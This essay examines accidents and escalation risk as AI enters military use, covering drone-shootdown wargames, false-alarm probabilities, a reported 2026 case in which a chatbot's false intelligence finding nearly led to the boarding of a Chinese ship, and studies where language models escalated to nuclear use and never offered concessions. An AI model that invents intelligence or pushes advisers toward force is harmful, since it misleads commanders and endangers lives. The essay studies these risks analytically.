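If machines replace people at the front, more of these accidents may destroy machines instead of killing people. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) tested whether the presence of a crew explained the difference.

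He recruited 28 people with US military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams of planners. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia, which was in a territorial dispute with an American ally, had just shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams heard that it was a Predator drone, and the other three heard that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

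All three teams that had lost a crew proposed a military strike, and none of the drone teams did. The drone teams proposed protests, sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force instead. Their players made jokes, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." The teams that had lost a crew were angrier, but they still tried to keep their strikes small, and one picked a single missile site.

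If the type of aircraft had made no difference, and three of the seven teams were going to propose strikes anyway, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that all three would be in the crewed group. In a separate survey, 158 US officers also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived, so deaths alone don't explain the result.

The players were all American, most of them were in the military, and Katunia could not shoot back. A president who had to answer to voters, or a country with only a few drones, might react differently. Drones may also make shootdowns more common. According to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, governments are more willing to send drones into disputes, and Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame that rivals may be more willing to shoot them down. If drones tripled the number of shootdowns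 but each was a tenth as likely to lead to strikes, the total number of strikes would still fall by 70%. If the difference in how leaders react were smaller, the total could rise.

The result applies only to the loss of a machine. If an automated weapon kills a crew by mistake, the victim's government is in the position of the three teams that proposed strikes. This is consistent with RAND's 2020 wargame, where the mood changed once machines had killed people.

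### Why the same alarm means more in a crisis

Petrov asked how likely an American attack was before he decided what to make of his screen. Bayes' rule shows how much that matters. Let *p* be the chance of an attack before any alarm, *d* the chance that the system detects a real attack and *f* the chance that it raises an alarm when there is none. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

*dp* / [*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

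A very good warning system might detect 99.9% of attacks and give a false alarm on 0.1% of nights without one. In a calm period, the chance of an attack on a given night might be 1 in 100,000. Over 10 million such nights, there would be about 100 attacks, nearly all detected, and about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms would signal a real attack.

In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack on a given night might be 1 in 100. Over 10,000 such nights, there would be about 100 attacks and about 10 false alarms, so about 91% of alarms would be real, even though the equipment had not changed.

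An officer who has learned to dismiss alarms in peacetime would therefore be wrong to dismiss one in a crisis. But the 91% depends on a guess about the enemy's intentions. If leaders think the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 100,000, they will be 91% sure that an attack is under way when the alarm is 99% likely to be false. Crises may also make false alarms more common, because there are more aircraft in the air and more jamming. If the false alarm rate rises to 1%, the 91% falls to about 50%.

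In January 2020, Iran had just fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and was expecting retaliation. An Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing 176 people, after apparently mistaking it for a cruise missile. An Iranian general said the operator had about ten seconds to decide whether to fire.

If the first system raises an alarm in the crisis but a second, independent and equally good one shows nothing, the chance that an attack is under way drops from 91% back to about 1%. Checking a second system ended the American alarms of 1979 and 1980. This works only if the two systems don't share a fault and there is time to look at the second one.

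Even if a warning of an attack were 91% likely to be real, launching nuclear weapons in response would carry a 9% chance of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. A country whose nuclear forces could survive a first strike and retaliate would therefore have good reason to wait.

### How much a clean record proves

Nobody would be writing about the 1980 alarm if it had ended in a full nuclear war. This *survivorship bias* makes the past look safer than it was. If 1,000 worlds each had ten nuclear false alarms, and each alarm had a 10% chance of causing a war that left no historians, about 350 worlds would avoid such a war. If the chance were 0.1%, about 990 would. In both cases, historians in the surviving worlds would see the same record of ten false alarms and no such war.

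Philosophers disagree about what the survivors should conclude. Survival is nearly three times as likely in the safer worlds, so it may be modest evidence that the danger was low. But if the survivors could not have observed anything else, perhaps they can learn nothing from it. Either way, the bias is much weaker for conventional incidents, because a war between the United States and Iraq in 1987 would have left plenty of people alive to record it.

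There have probably been too few incidents of either kind to test the earlier estimate. It implied that a serious incident in calm times has a 0.25% chance of leading to a major war. To be reasonably confident that the true chance is no higher, one would need about 1,200 such incidents without a war. For crises, the estimate was 9%, and ruling out a chance that high would take about 32 serious incidents during crises without a war. There are probably fewer well-documented cases between great powers than that, and they differ so much that it is hard to know which to count.

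How far each incident progressed is more informative than the fact that none led to war. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended before anyone called the president, so several safeguards remained, while fewer remained in the Cuban crisis. Lin-Greenberg cites minutes from 27 October 1962 in which Kennedy said that if Cuban air defences fired on more planes, the United States should bomb the missile sites. He held back after one mistake, but might not have done so after a second that week.

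It is also hard to tell good judgement from good luck. In November 1983 Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer, which some Soviet officials apparently feared was cover for a nuclear attack. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force general in charge of intelligence in Europe, noticed the activity and recommended no response. Lin-Greenberg treats this as a case of leaders recognising the danger and stepping back. But a secret US review in 1990 concluded that the officers had done the right thing by instinct, without knowing how worried the Soviet side might be. Historians still argue about how dangerous the episode was.

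### What carries over to AI

The record is most useful for predicting what governments do after a single mistake. Pakistan would have faced the same decision in 2022 if faulty software had launched the Indian missile. Leaders have held back after accidents that killed dozens or hundreds of people, and there is no obvious reason they would act differently if a machine were at fault. They might find it easier to forgive a malfunction than a pilot's decision, if they believed the explanation.

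This history is a poorer guide to whether anyone will catch the mistake in time. Petrov had minutes to decide, and the NORAD officers could telephone the radar stations. If an automated defence fires within seconds, people will make their first decision only after the shots are fired, as the American government did after the attack on the Stark had killed sailors. But the shooting had stopped by then, which was a big advantage. None of these incidents involved two automated forces that kept firing at each other, as would happen in a flash war.

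People are not always the better safeguard, though. Aegis had the right data about flight 655, but frightened sailors misreported it. A simple program that could not classify the plane as hostile while it was climbing might have saved 290 lives. A program could also have checked one set of sensors against another, which was the main test the NORAD officers used, and done it faster. It would have been less likely to reach Petrov's judgement that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, unless its designers had anticipated that.

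AI could also make mistakes harder to recognize. Pakistan saw one missile and Petrov saw warnings of five, and both times the small number suggested a mistake. A bad software update could make hundreds of drones fail in the same way at the same moment, which would look much more like a planned attack.

The greatest loss would be independent evidence, because an officer who asks for confirmation may get the same AI system's error in different words. Such errors can already reach people who command military forces, as the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo did in 2026.

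## What happens when AI advises on the use of force

People who get their facts from an AI system can reliably catch its mistakes only if they can see the evidence behind its answer or have separate evidence. Without either, an officer with full authority to refuse an attack may see no reason to do so. The false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 is the clearest public case of an armed force preparing to act on a chatbot's mistake.

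### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September, months after the event. They and the outlets that followed up their article describe this sequence:

1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
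2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found the chatbot's error and called the operation off.

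The account relies on four unnamed people. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two others said aircraft were already in the air, according to Gulf News' *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) notes that the Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. One source called the report "entirely false", but nobody has published an inspection of the cargo.

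Three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter refers only to a "potential AI-hallucination", according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. The sequence is detailed and plausible but still unconfirmed.

### Would boarding the ship have meant war?

One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out that too little evidence is public to tell whether the operation would have led even to a clash. A war would have required the boarding to go badly, China to respond with force, and both governments to keep fighting.

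The United States has wrongly accused a Chinese ship before, without using AI. In 1993 it claimed that the container ship Yinhe was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and helicopters followed the ship, which waited in international waters for about three weeks. It then docked in Saudi Arabia, where inspectors searched the cargo and found none of the chemicals. The United States refused to apologise and China was furious, but neither side fired a shot.

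But the two governments had agreed to that inspection. It would have been more dangerous for armed Americans to board a Chinese ship during a war, especially if the crew resisted and someone died. China's navy is also much stronger than it was in 1993, and it has kept warships in the Gulf of Aden since 2008. Even so, if the search had turned up ordinary cargo, both governments would probably have had days to argue before either had to decide whether to use more force. The boarding could have led to war, but that was probably unlikely.

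### Did human control work?

There is a good case that human oversight worked. Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた* argues that it did, because commanders kept the final decision and officials checked the information before acting on it. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with catching the mistake. An interception at sea takes hours to arrange, so the officials had far more time than Petrov did in 1983. They also had the authority to stop and could check the original intelligence, which is what human control in the strict sense requires.

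But the analyst had already accepted the chatbot's answer, other people had passed the report on, and planners had built an operation around it, all without catching the error. Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026) calls this a kind of authority laundering. Someone reading a chatbot's answer knows to be careful with it, but the next person sees a normal intelligence report that an analyst has apparently checked.

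How reassuring the episode is depends mostly on why officials rechecked the report. If every boarding requires someone to return to the original evidence, they would probably have found the error however convincing the report looked. If they checked only because one official felt uneasy, the same mistake could get through next time. Nobody has publicly explained which it was. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that officials decided to scrutinise the report only shortly before the operation, which sounds more like a late suspicion than a routine step, but a news outlet's wording is weak evidence.

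We also can't infer from one caught error what share of errors people catch. A source told CNN that this was not an isolated case. Most unnoticed mistakes would never become news. The senators' letter cites press reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in an American strike on Minab, Iran. If those reports are right, nobody caught the problem in time.

Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. Working faster makes checking harder, so more errors could get through even if AI made each report more accurate. Suppose an office writes 100 reports a week, 2% of them contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors. One bad report then gets out about every five weeks. Now suppose that with AI the office writes 300 reports a week and the error rate halves to 1%, but reviewers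 have a third as much time for each report and catch only 60% of the errors. An average of 1.2 bad reports would then get out each week, six times as many as before.

Schuler notes that the US military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

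### Who trusts the machine too much

The analyst's behaviour looks like automation bias, but the officers who prepared the boarding apparently didn't know that a machine had produced the finding. They trusted a familiar type of document. Training people to be sceptical of AI might have helped the analyst, but it wouldn't have helped the officers unless the report had labelled the parts that came from a chatbot.

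The largest experiment on automation bias in national security is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance on the AI also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and how the researchers described the AI.

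This result is a concern for an armed force that is giving AI to everyone at once, because a short training course could turn staff who distrust AI into staff who trust it too much. Getting them past that stage would take longer. The officials who spoke to CNN worried that younger analysts, who are used to these tools, trust them without enough scrutiny. This may be the same pattern, although people can use a chatbot every day without understanding how it fails.

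Horowitz and Kahn's participants were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Professionals can do better, but don't always. In 1998 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested airline pilots in a flight simulator, where a computer message falsely reported an engine fire while the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down, although the pilots also said that such a message alone would not be enough to establish a fire. About two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

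Because of the false memories, an intelligence analyst may sincerely but wrongly say yes when a supervisor asks, "Did you check this against anything else?" Asking to see the other evidence is a better test.

Government officials do not always favour advice from machines, though. In an experiment published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave Dutch civil servants advice that conflicted with other information. The civil servants were no more likely to follow the advice when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. Their task was routine personnel management, and a recent Dutch scandal over algorithms and welfare fraud may have made them wary.

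None of these studies tested how an officer with a boarding party waiting would respond to a fluent report. A closer test would give intelligence officers reports containing the same false finding, tell half of the officers that a chatbot had written theirs, and count how many in each group asked for the original evidence.

### When every agency asks the same model

A careful commander who receives an alarming report might ask a second agency for its view. This helps only if the second agency would make different mistakes from the first.

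HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises a warning about "synthetic consensus", in which agencies seem to agree independently but are partly repeating the output of the same models. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the armed services will probably all use similar models that draw on overlapping data. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN that internal systems are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Agencies may not notice the overlap, because the tools have different names.

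An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that 1 in 100 suspicious ships is carrying nuclear components, and that an agency's analysis flags 90% of those ships but also 10% of the innocent ones. If one agency flags a ship, the chance that the cargo is nuclear is only about 8%. If three agencies flag it and their errors are independent, the chance rises to about 88%. But if all three rely on the same model and the same data, the second and third opinions add nothing, and the chance is still about 8%.

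Partial overlap is nearly as misleading as complete overlap. If the agencies share one answer half the time and reach their own conclusions the other half, there is only about a 14% chance that three matching reports are correct. A commander who treated the reports as independent would put that chance at 88%.

Buying models from different companies would help less than one might expect. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

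Intelligence agencies made the same errors as one another long before they had language models. American planners checked a target in Belgrade against several databases before the bombing. The building was China's embassy, but all of the databases still listed the embassy at its old address, so the checks did not reveal the mistake. The bombing killed three Chinese citizens.

Agencies with separate expertise can catch each other's mistakes. In 2002 the CIA believed that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. Specialists at the US Department of Energy, who knew how enrichment equipment worked, correctly thought the tubes were for artillery rockets. If both agencies had put the same question to the same AI model, there might have been no dissent. But the specialists' dissent didn't prevent the invasion of Iraq the next year, so independent analysis is only useful if leaders are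 willing to listen to it.

For the ship, an independent check would have needed different evidence, such as a photograph of the cargo being loaded or an expert's reading of the manifest. Asking another chatbot about the same manifest and intercepts would have been a much weaker check.

### Language models in simulated crises

The chatbot in the ship case supplied false information. An AI adviser could also get its facts right but still recommend too much force, and researchers have tried to measure that danger by having models play wargames.

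The first widely discussed studies came out in 2024 and used models that are now very old. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight fictional countries over two simulated weeks. All five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Hirsh reports that Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, who worked on that study, used crises that resembled Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's threat to Taiwan.

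Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on a good deal, but the models could be more aggressive. Changes in the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the players did.

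Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported a longer set of games in *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios ranged from a test of an alliance to a regime fighting for its survival. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

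On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. They had 30 options, from complete surrender through protests, conventional fighting and nuclear alerts to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but no numbers showing which were more extreme. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew about the accident.

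Payne scored the options on a scale and recorded how often each model reached four levels:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides reached nuclear signalling in 95% of the games. Signalling covers alerts, posturing and demonstrations, so this figure is not the share of games in which a model used a nuclear weapon.

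Tactical use means using smaller nuclear weapons in the fighting. The percentages imply that models crossed this threshold in 32 of 42 cases, counting each side of the 21 games separately, so at least one side crossed it in at least 16 games. Actual use may have been a little less common, because the scale ranks a threat of strategic strikes above tactical use. A model that went straight from an alert to such a threat would apparently count as crossing the tactical threshold without firing a nuclear weapon.

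Models reached all-out nuclear war three times in the games. Two of these were accidents in which GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the program raised it to the maximum. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario about the fear of a first strike.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could explain part of the difference. If deadlines do have a large effect, that is a serious problem for testing, because a defence ministry could try a model on slow-moving crises, find it cautious, and then receive very different advice when an ultimatum is about to expire.

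The models also never chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved a concession, even when they were losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but in Fearon's terms, they never tried to find a settlement inside the bargaining range by accepting less.

These results are weak evidence about what a model would recommend to a real president. The games had winners and losers, and a side behind at the deadline had little to gain from restraint. The prompts described at least one leader as inclined to take risks. No real lives were at stake. There were no human players for comparison, and people also escalate in wargames. All three companies have since released stronger models, which could be more careful or just better at winning. Payne's finding that one model can seem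 passive in some crises and ruthless in others is probably more useful than any of the percentages.

### What moves a model towards intervention

A wargame has so many variables that it is hard to tell why a model escalated. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) used a much simpler test. A model read a short description of a crisis and gave a score from 0 to 100 for whether to intervene, where 100 meant definitely intervene. The five scenarios included a pre-emptive war, a humanitarian intervention and the defence of a partner whose island a great power was about to invade.

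Each description had seven details that could take one of two values:

- the chance of a quick victory
- public support at home
- military deaths
- civilian deaths
- economic damage
- international condemnation
- whether the opportunity to act was about to close

That makes 128 combinations for each scenario. Chupilkin ran each combination 100 times on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which gave 64,000 answers in total.

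The average score was 35, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50. Defending the partner had the highest average, at 43. High public support raised the score by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. Heavy military deaths, heavy civilian deaths, severe economic damage and universal condemnation each lowered it by only roughly 5 to 10 points, with civilian deaths having the smallest effect.

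If the effects simply add up, a war with strong public support scores about 36 when victory looks unlikely and 59 when it looks likely. A single optimistic estimate could therefore shift the model's advice from leaning against intervention to leaning towards it. That estimate might come from a contractor who wants to sell a weapon or from another AI system, and the model would have no way to detect that it was wrong. The overconfidence that has led people into wars could affect a model's advice even if the model isn't especially inclined to recommend war.

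The closing window of opportunity is the motive for preventive war, but it had a statistically significant effect on GPT-4o mini's advice only in the scenarios about pre-emptive war and a breakaway island. It had more influence on the advice of two more capable models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Chupilkin found that most models responded to the same factors but varied widely in their willingness to intervene. The average score was 2.1 for GPT-4o and 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was oddly less willing to intervene when victory was likely. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues also found large differences in 2025, when they tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios. The models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. A government that switches AI suppliers might therefore unintentionally change the advice it receives about war.

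It is unclear whether any of this is worse than human advice, since human advisers also care about public support and the chance of winning. The models gave scores out of 100 rather than making decisions. Several scenarios closely resemble real wars, so the models may have drawn on what people had written about Iraq or Ukraine. These models are also out of date, so the exact numbers matter less than the finding that one input could change the answer so much.

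### Advice without command

No government is known to let a language model command its forces, and Singer's argument about why leaders would keep nuclear launch to themselves makes it unlikely that one will soon. It is therefore fair to object that games in which models play presidents measure a danger that doesn't exist, since a model that fires nuclear weapons in a simulation can't do so in reality.

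But advisers can shape a decision without making it. They choose which facts and options reach the leader, and they estimate how likely each option is to succeed. Suppose a leader asks for five ways to respond to a blockade, and the model that drafts them behaves as Payne's models did. The list might contain five levels of pressure and no concession. The leader or a diplomat could still think of one, but people with an hour to decide tend to work from the list they are given.

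Leaders have already consulted chatbots about the use of force. Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro's kidnapping based on Grok's advice?* (2026) cites a TIME magazine report that in December 2025 President Trump asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Antena 3's *Înainte de capturarea lui Nicolas Maduro*, TIME's source was someone at the meeting, who said Grok had replied that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would celebrate. American forces captured him on 3 January 2026. Many Venezuelans did celebrate, and the source said Trump was impressed.

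TIME did not report that Grok had recommended the operation, and there is no evidence that its answer changed Trump's mind. The United States was already attacking Venezuelan boats that it linked to drug trafficking. The greater worry is that Trump may have come away trusting such forecasts more. One correct forecast is poor evidence that a system can predict how a country will react to an attack, since a chatbot that always predicted celebrations when a dictator fell would also have been right about Maduro.

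The wording of a leader's question can also determine much of the AI's answer. In *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?* (TIME, 2026), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo warns that AI could return leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". A leader who asks how people will react to a victory will hear about the victory, and will get a different briefing than if they had asked the same system what could go wrong in the first month.

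False precision is a related danger. In 2011, President Obama's advisers reportedly put the probability that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan at anywhere from 40% or lower to 95%, despite having largely the same evidence. The article that HeadTopics summarises imagines an AI system combining such estimates into a single figure of 63.7%. That figure would look more scientific than the advisers' discussion, but it would hide how much they disagreed and what they disagreed about.

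The same article proposes building AI that argues with decision-makers. It would look for the strongest competing explanation, separate facts from inferences and identify what is uncertain. This could help because a junior officer may be reluctant to tell a general that the plan rests on one doubtful report, while software has no career to protect and can challenge every report. In the case of the ship, it could have listed innocent uses for each item on the manifest and asked which original document showed that any of the cargo was nuclear.

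It would have to work from that document, though. If it received only the finished report, it might argue very well about when and how to stop and search the ship without questioning whether nuclear components were on board.

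## Whether a state would attack to stop a rival's AI

Even if two governments agreed on every fact, including that one of them would soon be much stronger, the other could still have reason to attack while it had the chance. AI could create that situation if the first country to build a very advanced system gained a large and lasting lead. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller calls preventive attack the pathway to conflict most relevant to the race for AGI. The leaders most likely to face that choice are those of the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons.

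### When waiting looks worse than fighting

A numerical example illustrates the commitment problem. Two states again dispute territory, but it is now worth 1 every year, and whoever wins a war keeps it for good. State A would win with probability 0.6 today, but its rival, B, is about to finish an AI system that will cut A's chance to 0.3. War would reduce each side's payoff by the equivalent of 0.1 a year.

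If A fights now, it can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 a year. If it waits, it can expect only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a year from a war, so B will need to offer A only 0.2 a year to keep the peace.

B can make concessions today, but the most it can give A is the whole territory until the AI is ready. Let *w* be the weight that A puts on the time after that, out of a total of 1. Waiting is then worth:

(1 − *w*) × 1 + *w* × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8*w*

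That is less than 0.5 whenever *w* is above 0.625. A government that has one year left to decide, and values each year 5% less than the one before, has a *w* of 0.95, so it would attack even if its rival had just offered it everything.

This depends on some strong assumptions. The attack has to stop the shift in power permanently, so bombing that delayed B's AI by a year would be worth much less. A also has to be sure the shift is coming. If A thinks there is only a 30% chance of it, and expects 0.5 a year otherwise, the threshold for *w* rises from 0.625 to about 0.85. B must be unable to commit to limiting its advantage, since A would lose its motive to attack if B could share its AI and keep A's chance at 0.6. Finally, A has to know when its opportunity to attack is about to end. If it knew exactly, it could take B's concessions and attack at the last moment. In practice it would probably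 be guessing, and could attack years too early or not at all.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios for a war to stop a rival's AI and judge its probability low in absolute terms. In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) quotes the four factors Burdette and Demelash think matter most: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect it to arrive fast and the leading country to stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to panic.

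Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This may be because the state with the monopoly is at its strongest just when it has most to lose, while a state that is falling behind would have to fight from a weaker position. In the example, suppose A already has the better AI, which gives it a 0.9 chance of winning, and B's progress will soon cut that to 0.5. Fighting now is worth 0.8 a year and waiting brings 0.4 later, so the threshold for *w* falls to about 0.33. The result is at least as much a warning about the country in front as about what China might do if it were losing, which is the subject of most discussion of preventive war.

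### Why AI probably won't cancel nuclear deterrence

If B can retaliate with nuclear weapons, so that A's losses from war are 0.6 instead of 0.1, fighting now is worth 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 to A. A would then accept whatever B offers today and lose the territory later rather than fight. The preventive motive disappears, even though A's chance of winning is still about to halve.

AI could revive the motive to attack if it removed the threat of retaliation. Fearon doubts that AGI could do this. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he applies the same argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

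He argues in part that some information doesn't exist for an AI to find. If a general picks a line of attack by tossing a coin in a private room, no AI can predict the choice before the order goes out. A missile crew can choose its next hiding place the same way, and decoys increase the number of targets.

A disarming attack would have to be close to perfect. Suppose, for illustration, that B has 200 nuclear weapons and A has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the failures are independent, A has only a 13% chance of destroying them all, and on average two survive. At 99.9% per weapon, that chance rises to 82%, which still leaves A with a nearly one in five risk of losing at least one city. To be reasonably confident of the 99.9%, A would need about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure, and it can't run even one against B's actual submarines and commanders. Fearon doubts that AI could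 reliably estimate the odds of an operation with so many untested steps, so a leader would have to take the estimate on trust.

Fearon points out that even if A could get into B's isolated command system, a cyberattack would disable it only temporarily. The number of B's weapons would be irrelevant while the system was down, but A would have to follow with a physical attack or overthrow B's government before the system recovered.

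A country can get around missile defence by delivering nuclear weapons some other way. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worried about American missile defence. A country that no longer trusted its missiles could also smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, a country could keep its missile submarines in a large lake, out of reach of the enemy's navy. Several of these responses are frightening in themselves, and Fearon accepts that an arms race to restore deterrence could be dangerous.

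He compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can therefore prevail even if its army is weaker. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade.

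This works less well for interests that are not vital. For example, Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He doesn't rule out a nuclear first strike either, but he considers a premeditated one unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can set such limits in advance. They compare people speculating whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. They add that hard-to-imagine threats aren't necessarily improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine.

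That is a good reason not to be certain, but it doesn't help a government decide what to do. Fearon notes that if AI might do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, immediately. His arguments about hiding, testing and delivery also apply to the attacker's hardware, which someone has to build and deploy however good the plan is. These arguments seem strong for the next several years, but they would be weaker if AI learned to manipulate the people in the command system, and Fearon says he has no answer to that.

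### What leaders believe

Leaders who wrongly expected a rival to gain the ability to launch a disarming strike might still attack, and Mueller thinks such beliefs matter more for stability than the actual rate of AI progress. Elsewhere he lists what enthusiasts expect from AGI: unstoppable military and cyber power, protection from nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools that could reshape an enemy's politics. A leader who believed all four might conclude that their state would not survive if a rival reached AGI first.

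In the example, that belief would restore the motive for war that nuclear weapons removed. Suppose A's leaders think they will lose their country as well as the territory if they fall behind, and they value that outcome at −1 a year. War at a cost of 0.6 is worth 0. Waiting is worth 1 − 2*w*, even if B concedes everything today, so war looks better once *w* exceeds 0.5.

If nuclear war would reduce A's payoff by 2, as in the earlier example of deterrence, fighting is worth −1.4 to A, which is worse than −1 however much weight A puts on the future. To attack a nuclear power, leaders would have to think that defeat in the AI race was worse than nuclear war, or that their attack would not lead to one. Some people did say "better dead than Red" during the Cold War, but no government acted on it. It is much easier to imagine leaders persuading themselves that a limited attack would stay limited.

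Clark points out that advisers who explain to government leaders how powerful AI could become may make an attack more likely. Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential if its rival is insecure, although he admits that the US government has less influence on expectations than companies trying to attract investors. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which lowers the risk of preventive war but may also lead them to ignore the danger of losing control of AI.

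### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller sorts the options into denial, punishment and reassurance.

Denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed. A country could defend its data centres, hide them, build them to withstand damage or duplicate them so that no single loss matters. It would have to pay for this in advance, and spreading computers across many sites is less efficient. Partial protection may not help much, because the attacker can target whatever is still exposed, including power lines, chip factories and researchers. Denial also works badly against cheap attacks, because a cyberattack with a 5% chance of success might be worth trying even though a missile campaign with the same odds isn't.

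Mueller also includes striking the rival's offensive capabilities first under this heading. This is a preventive attack, though he uses a different term. He warns that such a strike between the United States and China could set off a major war.

Punishment deters an attack by threatening retaliation. It suits the United States and China because both already have the weapons, and it should deter anything as large as an air campaign. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not be enough, though, because a state that is losing the AI race might be willing to sacrifice its own data centres to destroy the leader's more valuable ones. The threat is also much less believable against small attacks, and it fails if the victim can't tell who was responsible.

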